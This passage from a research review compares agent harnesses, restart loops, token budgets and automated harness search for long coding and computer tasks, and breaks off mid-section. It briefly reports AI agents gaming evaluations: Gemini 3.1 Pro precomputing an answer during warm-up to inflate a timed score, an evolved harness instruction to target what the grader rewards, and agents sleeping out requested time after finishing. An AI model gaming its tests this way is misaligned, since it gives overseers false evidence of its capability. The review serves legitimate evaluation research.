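An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next under the same conditions, and many harness comparisons ignore this. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated runs in the same harness. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%.

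No harness was consistently best. On the 445 easier tasks that could be scored, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. The second-run gap was statistically significant, but the gap over both runs combined was not.

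Liu and Han did find some larger effects, which depended on the model. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the easier tasks, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest ones. The deficit with Qwen probably arose because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, didn't prompt the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended that way, and all but one failed. A few lines of code might recover some of those points without changing the model's ability to plan.

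For some models, changing the harness affected cost more than score. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. For Opus 5.5, the difference in cost was under 10%. The fortyfold gap that Vats and Golev reported is therefore not typical.

Judging by these reruns, a 45-task test like Liu and Han's would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. The 8-point gap in Vats and Golev's test could easily be due to chance. So could the three-task gaps for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on the corrected CORE-Bench, but GPT-5.4's 17-task gap is almost certainly real.

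Even when total scores are similar, the harness can make a real difference to which tasks a model solves. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on the corrected CORE-Bench in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of 39 tasks, or 31%. That is well above the 13% Liu and Han found when repeating runs, though outcomes may vary more from run to run on CORE-Bench.

Another late-2026 comparison, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), tested three models on 642 repaired tasks in the mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi harnesses. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored between 95% and 98% in all three, so close to the benchmark's ceiling that no harness could have helped them much. Inkling, a weaker model, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

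In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found, across 52,168 runs, that the ranking of harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), however, one of seven harnesses, Hermes Agent, had the highest average score with each of the three models tested.

### Why the results differ

The largest gains often come from replacing a harness that worked badly. Liu and Han cite a harness in *Claw-SWE-Bench* that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A faulty setup can lower scores that much, but replacing a harness that already works offers no similar gain. METR started from harnesses that worked well, so Claude Code and Codex had less room to improve on them. CORE-Agent evidently suited some models badly, especially GPT-5.4.

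Very small models can also gain a great deal from a harness, because it does things for them that a larger model does itself. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for models that run on a laptop. It checks that the required files exist and work before letting the agent finish. One model with about two billion parameters scored 0.821 in this harness and 0.271 in the best of three others. Most of its runs in the other harnesses scored zero, and nearly all stopped within two minutes, although they had at least ninety, so much of the agent's persistence came from the harness. Wang and Huang designed both the harness and the tasks, so the tasks may have favoured it. But in a later test on tasks they had not used in designing the harness, turning off most of these checks lowered the average score by 0.152.

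A model may also do best in the harness its maker trained it to use. The CORE-Bench team suggested this for Opus 4.5, and also that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might have helped older models but held back newer ones. Opus 4.1 had done better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code. Fine-tuning on runs from a single harness can make a model dependent on it, and Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models lost up to 29 points when moved to another harness.

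Among leading models, though, the advantage of the maker's harness looks small. On 53 tasks in *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark about software for running AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent. In their makers' harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% (Codex) and Opus 5 scored 69.8% (Claude Code). In Liu and Han's test, Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than elsewhere on the hardest tasks, and about 2 points better on the rest. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that one general harness reproduced the published scores, within the margin of error, for 61 of 66 model-benchmark pairs.

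The effect of a harness also depends on the type of task. Among models with at least three entries on the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line benchmark, Guo and colleagues found a median spread of 13.6 points across harnesses. Opus 4.6 ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code to 76.4% in another harness. These spreads probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary change of harness, because developers choose which results to submit and can tune a harness to the benchmark. Still, they show that careful tuning for one kind of work may bring gains that METR's test of general coding tools would not have revealed.

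Task length limits all these comparisons. Vats and Golev stopped each attempt after 15 minutes, and Dan and colleagues after 50. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and the strongest models had nearly exhausted even the expanded set. In a reply to the critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, METR accepts that the set has too few long tasks.

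Many of these tasks fit inside one context window, so compaction and notes files make little difference. Liu and Han's hardest tasks sometimes overflowed it. With Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of 45 attempts in a mini-SWE-agent run ended because the history no longer fitted, while Claude Code and OpenCode compacted the history and lost at most one attempt this way. Compaction let the agent keep working, but most of the 11 attempts were on tasks that the model also failed in the other two harnesses. Runs of twelve hours or more, which fill the window many times over, are a better test of whether compaction and notes files help an agent finish tasks it otherwise couldn't.

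## Runs of twelve hours and more: restart loops and token budgets

An agent that works overnight can fail in ways that a fifteen-minute test never reveals. It may stop after an hour because it wrongly concludes that it has finished. Its process may crash, or the connection to the model may drop. It may lose what it had worked out because of a restart or a poor summary. Software around the model can address all of these problems, so one would expect a harness to matter most in long runs.

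### Why long runs end early

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to keep working on a task for a stated time. It used 222 tasks and three requested times for each, from about a minute to 60 hours. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. When given the longest requested time for each task, it stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after about 30% of that time. Across all requested times, GPT-6 Astra in Codex finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Astra ran about 12 times longer and Fable about twice as long.

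This difference comes mostly from the models. The researchers also ran each model in the other's harness, with requests of up to 80 minutes, and measured how closely running time followed the request. On their scale, 1 means doubling the request doubles the running time, and 0 means the request has no effect. Astra scored 0.92 in Codex and 0.78 in Claude Code. Fable scored 0.23 in Codex and 0.07 in Claude Code.

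An agent that keeps running may not be doing anything useful. In 14 of 158 Astra runs with usable transcripts, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was nearly up. For all three agents tested, the longest requested run time produced the same score as the shortest on nearly two-thirds of tasks and a higher score on only about a quarter. Many of these tasks were short questions, where extra hours could hardly help.

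*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of day-long tasks from ByteDance's Seed research group, recorded far more service interruptions with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour. Crashes and lost connections have little to do with the model's abilities, but the benchmark treats them as part of the test because an agent deployed for hours will encounter them too.

### Stop hooks, goal mode and the Ralph loop

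A stop hook is harness code that runs when the agent tries to finish. If time remains, it sends the agent back to work. Automatic resumption does the same after a crash, a full context window or a failed connection. If an agent exits early, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how agents use very large budgets, resumes it from where its session ended, until it has used 100 million tokens.

Goal mode builds a similar loop into Codex. The user types a goal, which serves as both the starting prompt and the test of completion, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Prompting*. Willison (2026) explains in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that the harness adds another prompt at the end of each turn, and that Codex continues until it judges the goal complete or uses up its token budget. The user can pause or clear the goal. OpenAI made the feature generally available on 21 May 2026, according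 to the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026).

Willison calls goal mode OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop, a restart loop that the software developer Geoffrey Huntley devised in about May 2025, by the account in Conffab's *Origin Story* (2026). The name comes from Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. In an interview, Dev Interrupted's *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, Huntley discusses it as a way to manage context rot and avoid compaction. EdgeBench's version works like this:

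1. The harness starts a new agent, with an empty context, in the existing project folder.
2. The agent reads a progress file, continues the work and updates the file.
3. The agent stops, or the harness ends its turn after two hours.
4. The harness adds the grader's feedback to the progress file and starts the next agent.

The cycle can repeat up to 100 times. Goal mode relies on one session retaining its task, while the Ralph loop relies on each new agent working out the state of the task from the files.

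### What the loops added on EdgeBench

EdgeBench has 134 tasks, including rewriting the Git program in another language, proving theorems and playing strategy games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each task, by the benchmark's estimates. Agents can submit their work to a hidden grader, read the feedback and try again.

EdgeBench compared harnesses on 14 of these tasks and gave every run 12 hours. The simple setup was one continuing session that already had a stop hook and automatic resumption. The table gives each setup's average score out of 100 and the number of tasks on which it scored highest, with one tie counted for both.

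| Setup (EdgeBench) | GPT-5.5, average | GPT-5.5, tasks led | GPT-5.4, average | GPT-5.4, tasks led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple setup | 42.6 | 4 | 26.1 | 4 |
| Goal mode | 43.1 | 4 | 31.8 | 5 |
| Ralph loop | 43.4 | 7 | 27.6 | 5 |

Neither addition raised GPT-5.5's score by a full point. GPT-5.4 gained 5.7 points from goal mode, but more than four-fifths of that gain came from two programming tasks. On the other twelve tasks, goal mode added an average of 1.2 points. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 in the simple setup added 16.5 points.

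Scores on some single tasks changed much more than the averages. With the Ralph loop, GPT-5.5 rose from 77.0 to 97.3 on writing a storyboard for an advertisement, but fell from 72.4 to 52.6 on building a compiler for a new programming language. On one large mathematical proof, the simple setup beat both alternatives with both models. A proof may depend on a line of thought that is hard to write down in a progress file. But each combination had at most three runs, and some with GPT-5.4 had only one or two, so chance could also explain such differences.

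EdgeBench did not run the 14 tasks without the stop hook and automatic resumption, so its result shows only that elaborate restart methods add little to a harness that already keeps the agent running. The contribution of those two basic devices is still unknown and could be large.

Two further experiments with Opus 4.8 looked at what the agent carries forward. On 17 tasks, one continuous 12-hour run scored an average of 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour attempts. Unlike the Ralph loop, each new attempt discarded the files as well as the context, so the gap measures the value of everything the agent had built and learned.

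The other experiment compared context windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens on 42 tasks. The larger window led by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after twelve. Files and summaries therefore did not fully replace a long context, though they nearly did on the shorter tasks that Belcak and colleagues tested. If each compaction had left the agent more confused, the gap should have grown during the run, but it did not.

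Running for longer had steadily diminishing returns. Averaged over all 134 tasks, each model's best score so far followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time:

S(*t*) = S_max / (1 + (*t*_mid / *t*)^β)

Here S_max is the score the curve approaches, *t*_mid is when the agent reaches half that score, and β sets how steep the rise is. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours and 0.4 between the tenth and twelfth. Progress on single tasks was much less regular, with long plateaus and abrupt breakthroughs.

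### LongHorizon-Harness and independent checks

An agent can also run for hours without stopping and make no progress. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that noticed a dialog box was not responding, then kept trying it for more than 400 steps, even though the observation was in its history.

LongHorizon-Harness, built at the Chinese company Alibaba, keeps the record of the task away from the agent doing the work. Each round has three roles:

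1. A manager reads the record, chooses one subtask and writes down how to tell when it is complete. The manager has no access to the computer.
2. An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context, within 30 minutes.
3. An auditor, also in a fresh context, inspects the result with tools that can't change it. The manager then updates the record from the audit, and the harness discards the executor's history.

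Anthropic's application builder also separated building from checking, but the rule here is stricter, since work doesn't count as done just because the executor reports it. In the frozen dialog box case, the record listed the evidence still missing, later executors found it another way, and the score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

The main test on long computer work was OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 desktop tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Qwen 3.7-Plus, a model from Alibaba, fully completed three tasks (2.8%) in the benchmark's official run and nine (8.3%) in LongHorizon-Harness. Its average score with partial credit rose from 21.5% to 35.2%, and its output tokens per task rose from 28,900 to 104,000. Opus 4.7 went from seven completed tasks to twelve on a subset of 34.

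These comparisons keep the model fixed but change more than the record-keeping. In the official runs, the agent took one action at a time, while LongHorizon-Harness could switch between the screen and the command line. Some of the gain may come from this extra freedom. Letting Opus 4.7 send several actions together raised its official score on the full benchmark from 13.9% to 18.2%.

Ma and colleagues made a fairer comparison on WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks mix screen and command-line work. They ran Qwen 3.7-Plus in Claude Code alone, then in LongHorizon-Harness with Claude Code as the executor. With the harness, the pass rate rose from 51.8% to 80.7%, and the model used 2.3 times as many tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the command-line benchmark, the pass rate rose from 69.7% to 77.2% with 24% fewer tokens.

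Ma and colleagues found smaller gains, and some losses, on several kinds of short analytical task. They infer that the harness helps less when a single skill, such as visual perception, mathematics or algorithm design, is the bottleneck. An auditor may notice that an answer is wrong, but if the model can't read the chart, another attempt won't help much. The inference is plausible, but the evidence on vision is mixed, because WeaveBench's design and 3D modelling tasks presumably need good vision and yet gained the most, 60 and 50 points.

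The harness can also help a weaker model outscore a stronger one. On WeaveBench's 17 game tasks, Qwen scored 0.733 in LongHorizon-Harness, while Opus 4.7 scored 0.680 in plain Claude Code. Qwen used 34.3 million tokens per task, up from 10.7 million. Opus also improved in LongHorizon-Harness, to 0.809, and its token use fell from 16.5 million to 11.1 million, probably because it needed fewer repeated rounds.

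### Raising the token budget

The simplest change to a harness is to let the agent use more tokens. The token budget is a software setting that anyone paying for the model can raise without training anything. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect of raising it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports time horizons on cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. The doubling times in the table come from The Decoder's report on the study.

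| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of one recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| Horizon at the frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
| Time for the frontier horizon to double | 67 to 91 days | 40 to 50 days |

The frontier time horizon grew sevenfold with no change to model weights, whereas METR's earlier comparison of harnesses found no clear gain. The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be progressing, since the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

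A low cap hides ability because longer tasks need more tokens. Across cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed grew roughly as a power of the time a skilled person would take:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*k*, with *k* between about 0.7 and 1.0

A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed *The Last Ones*, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. By the same formula, 20 times the budget should be enough for tasks at least 20 times as long. The measured horizon grew by much less, so many of the remaining failures must have had causes other than the cap.

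A model can use a large token budget only if the harness manages its context. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each call adds 2,000 tokens to the history and the model processes all of it again. The agent uses 2.5 million tokens in about 50 calls, and its history is then only 100,000 tokens long. Using 50 million tokens takes about 223 calls, by which point the history would be 446,000 tokens, more than twice the size of a 200,000-token window. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, compaction made runs of 50 million tokens possible, at an average cost of about $10 each.

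The same study found that newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Many older ones soon stopped improving because they lost track of the state of the task, planned poorly or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI could not say exactly how much the harness and the model each contributed. But it gave old and new models the same type of harness, so the difference between them probably comes from training.

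*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind much of AISI's July report, used a single simple harness to compare newer and older models on how many tasks they could solve in at least two attempts, how consistently they solved them and how many tokens they needed. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and solved them more consistently on five. Token savings were less regular. A larger budget therefore helps newer models mainly because they can finish harder tasks on which an older model would have kept failing.

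The gain depends heavily on the type of work. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though they tested only 12 problems from the set. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. Scores on medical questions improved almost not at all beyond the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. In the cybersecurity tests, the harness also signalled when the agent had succeeded, which a real target might not do.

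The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI noted in May that its longer estimates depended on only six tasks of eight hours or more. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap partly because models succeed too often without the cap for it to calculate a horizon.

### Longer tasks or weaker baselines

Harness effects might grow with task length, or these studies might have started from setups that were easy to improve. Several results favour the second explanation. In EdgeBench's 12-hour runs, goal mode and the Ralph loop added little to a setup that already had a stop hook and automatic resumption.

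On the 17 game tasks in WeaveBench, too, LongHorizon-Harness helped Qwen most where it had almost completely failed in plain Claude Code. The six tasks on which Qwen had scored 0.04 or less there account for about 97% of its total improvement. Its average score on the other eleven rose by only about 0.01.

A short time limit can also make one harness look much better than another. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Codex and in Terminus-2, the benchmark's simple baseline harness. Codex led by about 20 points under the standard time limits. Most of that gap disappeared when agents had up to 32 times as long, because Codex had mainly been faster.

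More time alone can improve results as much as redesigning the harness. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write training data for other models, one model scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes. Anyone who gives a new harness more time or tokens than the old one could easily credit the design for gains that came from the larger budget.

None of these studies ran a clean test, which would use one model on similar tasks of one, ten and a hundred hours, with each device switched on and off and a budget that never ran out. For now, weak baselines explain most of the large gains, but a setup that works for short tasks can be a weak baseline for long ones. A budget of 2.5 million tokens may be plenty for a half-hour task, but no model AISI has tried can complete a 20-hour network attack within it.

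## Harnesses improved by AI agents

People designed most of the harnesses described so far by reading records of failed runs, working out what went wrong and rewriting the code. AI agents can now do this work too, without changing the weights of the model inside the harness. If this approach works well, someone could make an existing model better at long tasks within hours or days, and then repeat the process.

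### The search loop

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe one such search:

1. The system runs a fixed model in several starting harnesses on a set of tasks. It saves each harness's code, its scores and a full record of its runs.
2. A coding agent, called the proposer, reads these files, looks for the causes of failure and writes new harnesses. Here the proposer was Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.
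3. The system checks that each new harness works, tests it on the same tasks and saves the results.
4. The cycle repeats, typically for 20 rounds and about 60 harnesses.

The aim is to find the harness *H* with the highest expected score on a type of work:

*H** = arg max E[*r*(*H*, *x*)]

Here *x* is a task of that type and *r* is the score. The search can only estimate this expectation from the tasks it has, so it may pick a harness that works well only on those tasks.

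The proposer produced much better harnesses when it could read full records. On text classification, its median harness scored 50.0% with full records, 34.9% with scores and summaries, and 34.6% with scores alone. The summaries evidently left out the details that explained the failures.

Lee and colleagues' search produced a harness with which Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the top of the range that Guo and colleagues found for that model. But one of its starting harnesses, built by people, already scored 74.7%. Lee and colleagues also searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, although they checked the code for task-specific shortcuts.

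Other searches use stricter rules. *AutoSaddler* (2026) bars the proposer from the evaluation code, so the proposer can't raise its score by changing the test. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes an acceptance gate that requires that the changed code actually runs and that scores don't fall on separate validation tasks. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the same model in the same harness does the tasks and proposes the changes, so a better harness could also help it write the next one. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, Weng (2026) counts a model's improvements to its own deployment system as recursive self-improvement in a broad sense.

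### RiseHarness

*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents RiseHarness, a search for better harnesses developed mainly at the Chinese company Tencent. RiseHarness starts from the Terminus-2 harness and runs an agent four times on each of 100 hard command-line tasks. It then picks out flipping tasks, which the agent passes in some runs and fails in others with the same model and harness. At the start, 34 tasks flipped for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 20 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

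If the agent passes a task with probability *p*, the chance of seeing both outcomes in four runs is

P(flip) = 1 − *p*⁴ − (1 − *p*)⁴

This is about 88% when *p* is 0.5 and 19% when *p* is 0.05. The search therefore concentrates on tasks the model can already do some of the time, and gets no information from tasks that always fail.

For each task with both successful and failed runs, RiseHarness compares one of each. It reads a record of what the agent saw and did, a separate record of what the harness did internally, and a handbook that links the harness's behaviour to its code. It then groups similar problems, looks at how other harnesses handle them and writes a change. The change goes through a short trial and then a full test of 400 runs. RiseHarness keeps it if the overall pass rate beats the baseline.

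In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to build a service from a specification supplied as an image. In the failed run, it read the numbers in only one way, with text-recognition software, and declared them verified. In the successful run, it cropped and enlarged parts of the image, tried several settings and got a different value. RiseHarness added a check in response. If the agent says it has finished after reading an important value in only one way, the harness sends it back once to read the value another way.

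The next table gives average pass rates, including those from swapping the two models' final harnesses.

| Model and tasks (Wang, Shi and colleagues) | Starting harness | Own evolved harness | Other model's evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, search tasks | 50.3% | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78.7% | 81.7% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, search tasks | 56.8% | 64.0% | 58.3% |
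| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.2% | 75.3% | 73.0% |

Each model scored 2 to 6 points lower in the other's harness than in its own, but in three of the four comparisons it still did better than in the starting harness. DeepSeek's harness had gained four checks on whether the work was finished, while GPT-6 Sol's had gained ways to recover from a lost terminal session, display changes saved to files and show evidence of earlier work when the agent declared the task complete.

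DeepSeek improved mainly in reliability. The share of search tasks it passed in all four runs rose from 37% to 51%, while the share it passed at least once rose only from 71% to 73%. This is a modest overhang, because the harness helped the model do more consistently what it could already do occasionally. The added reliability should matter for long plans, where one mistake can ruin the rest.

The size of the gain is uncertain. DeepSeek's final harness scored 59.8% in the test that led RiseHarness to adopt it and 64.0% when the researchers ran the same code again. By the first figure, the gain over the starting harness was 3 points rather than 7. Adding the final check lowered DeepSeek's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 79.5% to 75.3%, so the check may have suited the search tasks better than others.

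### The LongCat-2.0 experiment

Many research tasks take far longer than RiseHarness's tasks. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tried a small search on tasks where an agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve a program or a model. A score of 0 to 1 compares the result with the original version and an expert's solution.

The experiment began with Claude Code running LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese company Meituan. Opus 4.8 studied how the agent behaved on three randomly chosen tasks about making computer systems more efficient. Over four rounds, Opus changed only the harness's opening instructions, some standing rules and a few hooks. The researchers then froze the harness and tested it more widely.

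| Where Li, Yang and colleagues tested the evolved harness | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| The three seed tasks, LongCat-2.0 | +0.12 |
| Other system-optimisation tasks, LongCat-2.0 | +0.06 |
| System-optimisation tasks, GPT-5.5 | +0.03 |
| Unrelated task families | No clear gain |

The gain halved on similar tasks that the search had not used, and halved again with another model. For comparison, switching GPT-5.5 from Claude Code to two other harnesses raised its average across all 36 tasks by 0.014 and 0.019. The 0.03 gain is therefore encouraging but small, and could be partly due to chance.

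The changes make sense for long work. The harness included instructions to save every verified improvement and restore the best version before finishing. After every five saved changes, a hook prompted the agent to check whether progress had stalled and, if so, suggested a larger change of approach. On one task, the agent responded by switching from Python to C, a faster language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

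The evolved harness also included an instruction to identify what the grader actually rewards. That instruction could focus the agent on the real goal or encourage it to exploit the test. In a separate experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues gave agents lessons from the agents' own earlier tasks. One lesson led Gemini 3.1 Pro to calculate an answer during the warm-up and return it during the timed test. The best score rose by 0.62, but the program was no faster.

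### Overfitting to the test tasks

Google published two studies of automated harness improvement in autumn 2026. One of them, *RRSI* (2026), directly addresses overfitting by limiting how many changes a new harness can combine and using a critic to reject changes that only suit the benchmark. It also removes parts that add too little or cost too much, as Rajasekaran did by hand with Anthropic's application builder. Even with these restrictions, gains reached 14.1 points on the tasks used for the search but at most 4.7 on five other benchmarks.

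In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found no average gain on new tasks. They split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for the harness search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final test. The average score across Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini was 63.2% both before and after the search.

Retrying with the same harness also worked better than changing it between attempts. Five attempts with the original harness solved 82.0% of the full set, compared with 79.0% for five attempts with a changing harness, where a task counted as solved if any attempt passed its tests. Some of the apparent progress in a search may therefore come from making more attempts.

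In contrast, *Self-Harness* (2026) found large gains when MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GLM-5 each improved their own harness. Their pass rates on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks rose by 14 to 21 percentage points. The models started between 24% and 43%, which left more failures for a better harness to fix. Low starting rates can't fully explain the different results, though, because GPT-5.4 mini started at only 54% in the test by Wang, Zhu and colleagues and got slightly worse. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) notes that such studies are hard to compare because they use different starting harnesses, budgets and scoring.

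*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) shows why it matters which changes to a harness are kept. Models built 27 harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the agent must discover, and revised each one twice after playing five games. On 20 other games, the revisions added an average of 2.8 points (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4). Each revision replaced the version before it, even if it was worse. Choosing the version that did best on the first five games would have raised the gain to 4.5 points (95% interval 0.8 to 8.7).

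### Changing the harness during a task

Overfitting matters much less if the harness only has to work for one task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also let agents revise their harness while playing a single game. On 25 ARC-AGI-3 games, with 2,000 actions allowed, this raised Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 with a fixed harness to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. The scores reflect how far the agent gets and how few actions it needs compared with a person.

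Better notes explain only part of the improvement. When the agents could revise only their memory, Opus 4.8 averaged 59.3 and GPT-5.6 Terra 25.9. The rest of the improvement came from new tools and instructions, such as a program that compares successive screens. GPT-5.6 Terra's score on one game rose from 11.8 to 100, so harness changes can sometimes do more than make an existing success more reliable. The gains were smaller in 12-hour runs on five EdgeBench games, where Opus 4.8 rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4 from 45.9 to 49.8.

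This is probably the most worrying result for the coherence threshold, since the harness of an agent pursuing a long plan would only have to work for that plan. But games give frequent and accurate feedback, which many real plans don't. Revising the harness on Terminal-Bench without test results to guide the changes lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

*Harness^2* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Google's other study, aims to improve harnesses without an answer key. An editor model proposes two changes, runs the task with each and combines whatever seems to have helped. This raised scores by up to 11.5 points on office, web and coding tasks. The main experiments used Opus 4.8 to edit harnesses for GLM-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so some of the improvement may reflect Opus's ability. The researchers also report gains when the same model edited the harness and performed the tasks.

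### How long a search takes

The searches vary widely in size, and few of the studies report total time or cost.

| Search | Reported size | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | About 60 harnesses over 20 rounds | A few hours |
| RiseHarness | 400 runs in each full test | No total given |
| LongCat-2.0 experiment | Four rounds on three tasks | 2–12 hours and about $3.90 per run |
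| Harness^2 | 4 runs per task, or 20 in its larger version | No total given |

A search that takes a few hours could finish many times in the one to two weeks METR usually needs to evaluate a model. It also doesn't require access to the model's weights, so anyone who can pay for enough runs can try it.

Long tasks slow the search down. Running many attempts in parallel shortens each round, but the next round can't begin until the results are in:

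minimum search time ≈ number of rounds × length of one run

Four rounds of the LongCat tasks would take between 8 hours and two days. Twenty rounds would take 10 days with 12-hour tasks and 20 weeks with week-long tasks. Money can become a limit too. With Opus 4.7, a run on the tasks used by Li, Yang and colleagues cost about $90 on average, so testing each new harness with 400 runs would cost about $36,000. *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (2026) mentions a method, Task-CoEvolve, that reduces this cost by choosing which validation tasks to run, but the method can't make a week-long task finish sooner.

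Searching on short tasks would avoid the delay if the resulting harness also worked on much longer ones, but none of these studies tests that directly. The LongCat result shows some transfer between similar tasks, but those tasks all took hours, and the benefit didn't clearly extend to other kinds of work.

A new model may also need a new search, because RiseHarness's swaps suggest that much of the benefit is specific to a particular model. Some designs still work well with other models. Lee and colleagues used one model to choose a method for retrieving solved mathematics problems, and the method also helped four models not used in the search. The average gain across all five was 4.7 points over no retrieval, but only 1.3 points over ordinary keyword search.

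Better models also propose better harnesses. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, after coding agents had improved greatly. Faster progress in harnesses may therefore depend on progress in training, even when the search doesn't change the model's weights.

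## Training a model to do without its harness

An automated search improves the harness but doesn't change the model, so the gain disappears if the harness is removed. Training might make the gain permanent by getting the model to internalise the harness, that is, to learn in its weights what the harness used to supply. In the long run, an agent's coherence will still depend on outside support for anything the model can't internalise.

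### A teacher with a harness and a student without one

In October 2026, Gai, Block and Risteski reported the most direct test in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. A student model learns by imitating the traces of a teacher model that works inside a harness. These traces record the steps the teacher took, including its dead ends. The student then has to match the teacher in a single run with no harness.

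Most of the experiments used two simple tasks. In one, the model writes a string of 64 brackets of four kinds and must close every bracket with one of the same kind, in the right order. The other is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target. The puzzles used a 5×5 grid with up to three walls and took 3 to 15 moves to solve.

One harness lets the model go back on a bad step. After the model proposes a step, the harness compares the chance of finishing correctly before the step, *V*(before), with the chance after it, *V*(after). It then undoes the step with probability

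P(undo) = max(ε, 1 − *V*(after) / *V*(before))

where ε is a small minimum. A step that cuts the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2 therefore has a 75% chance of being undone. The other harness, for Sokoban only, is a version of A* search. It keeps a queue of board positions and always continues from the one with the lowest total of moves made and estimated distance left. The model's job is to pick the two most promising moves from each position.

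The base model and the student each had about 680,000 parameters, tiny by current standards. With A* search, the teacher solved 99% of puzzles like those in training and 98% of a set whose solutions were mostly longer. Students that learned only from traces did worse than the base model without any harness. Students that started as copies of the base model stayed close to its level, far below the teacher. Gai and colleagues varied the number of traces from 1,000 to 20,000, trained for longer, mixed in ordinary solved examples and changed which puzzles the traces came from, but none of these changes closed the gap.

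The comparison is somewhat unfair to the student because the teacher had information the student lacked. One version of the backtracking harness estimated each chance of success by having the model finish the puzzle 1,000 times and counting the valid solutions. The student had no trial runs and nothing to check its work, so some of the gap may reflect missing feedback rather than a skill the student failed to learn.

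### What narrowed the gap

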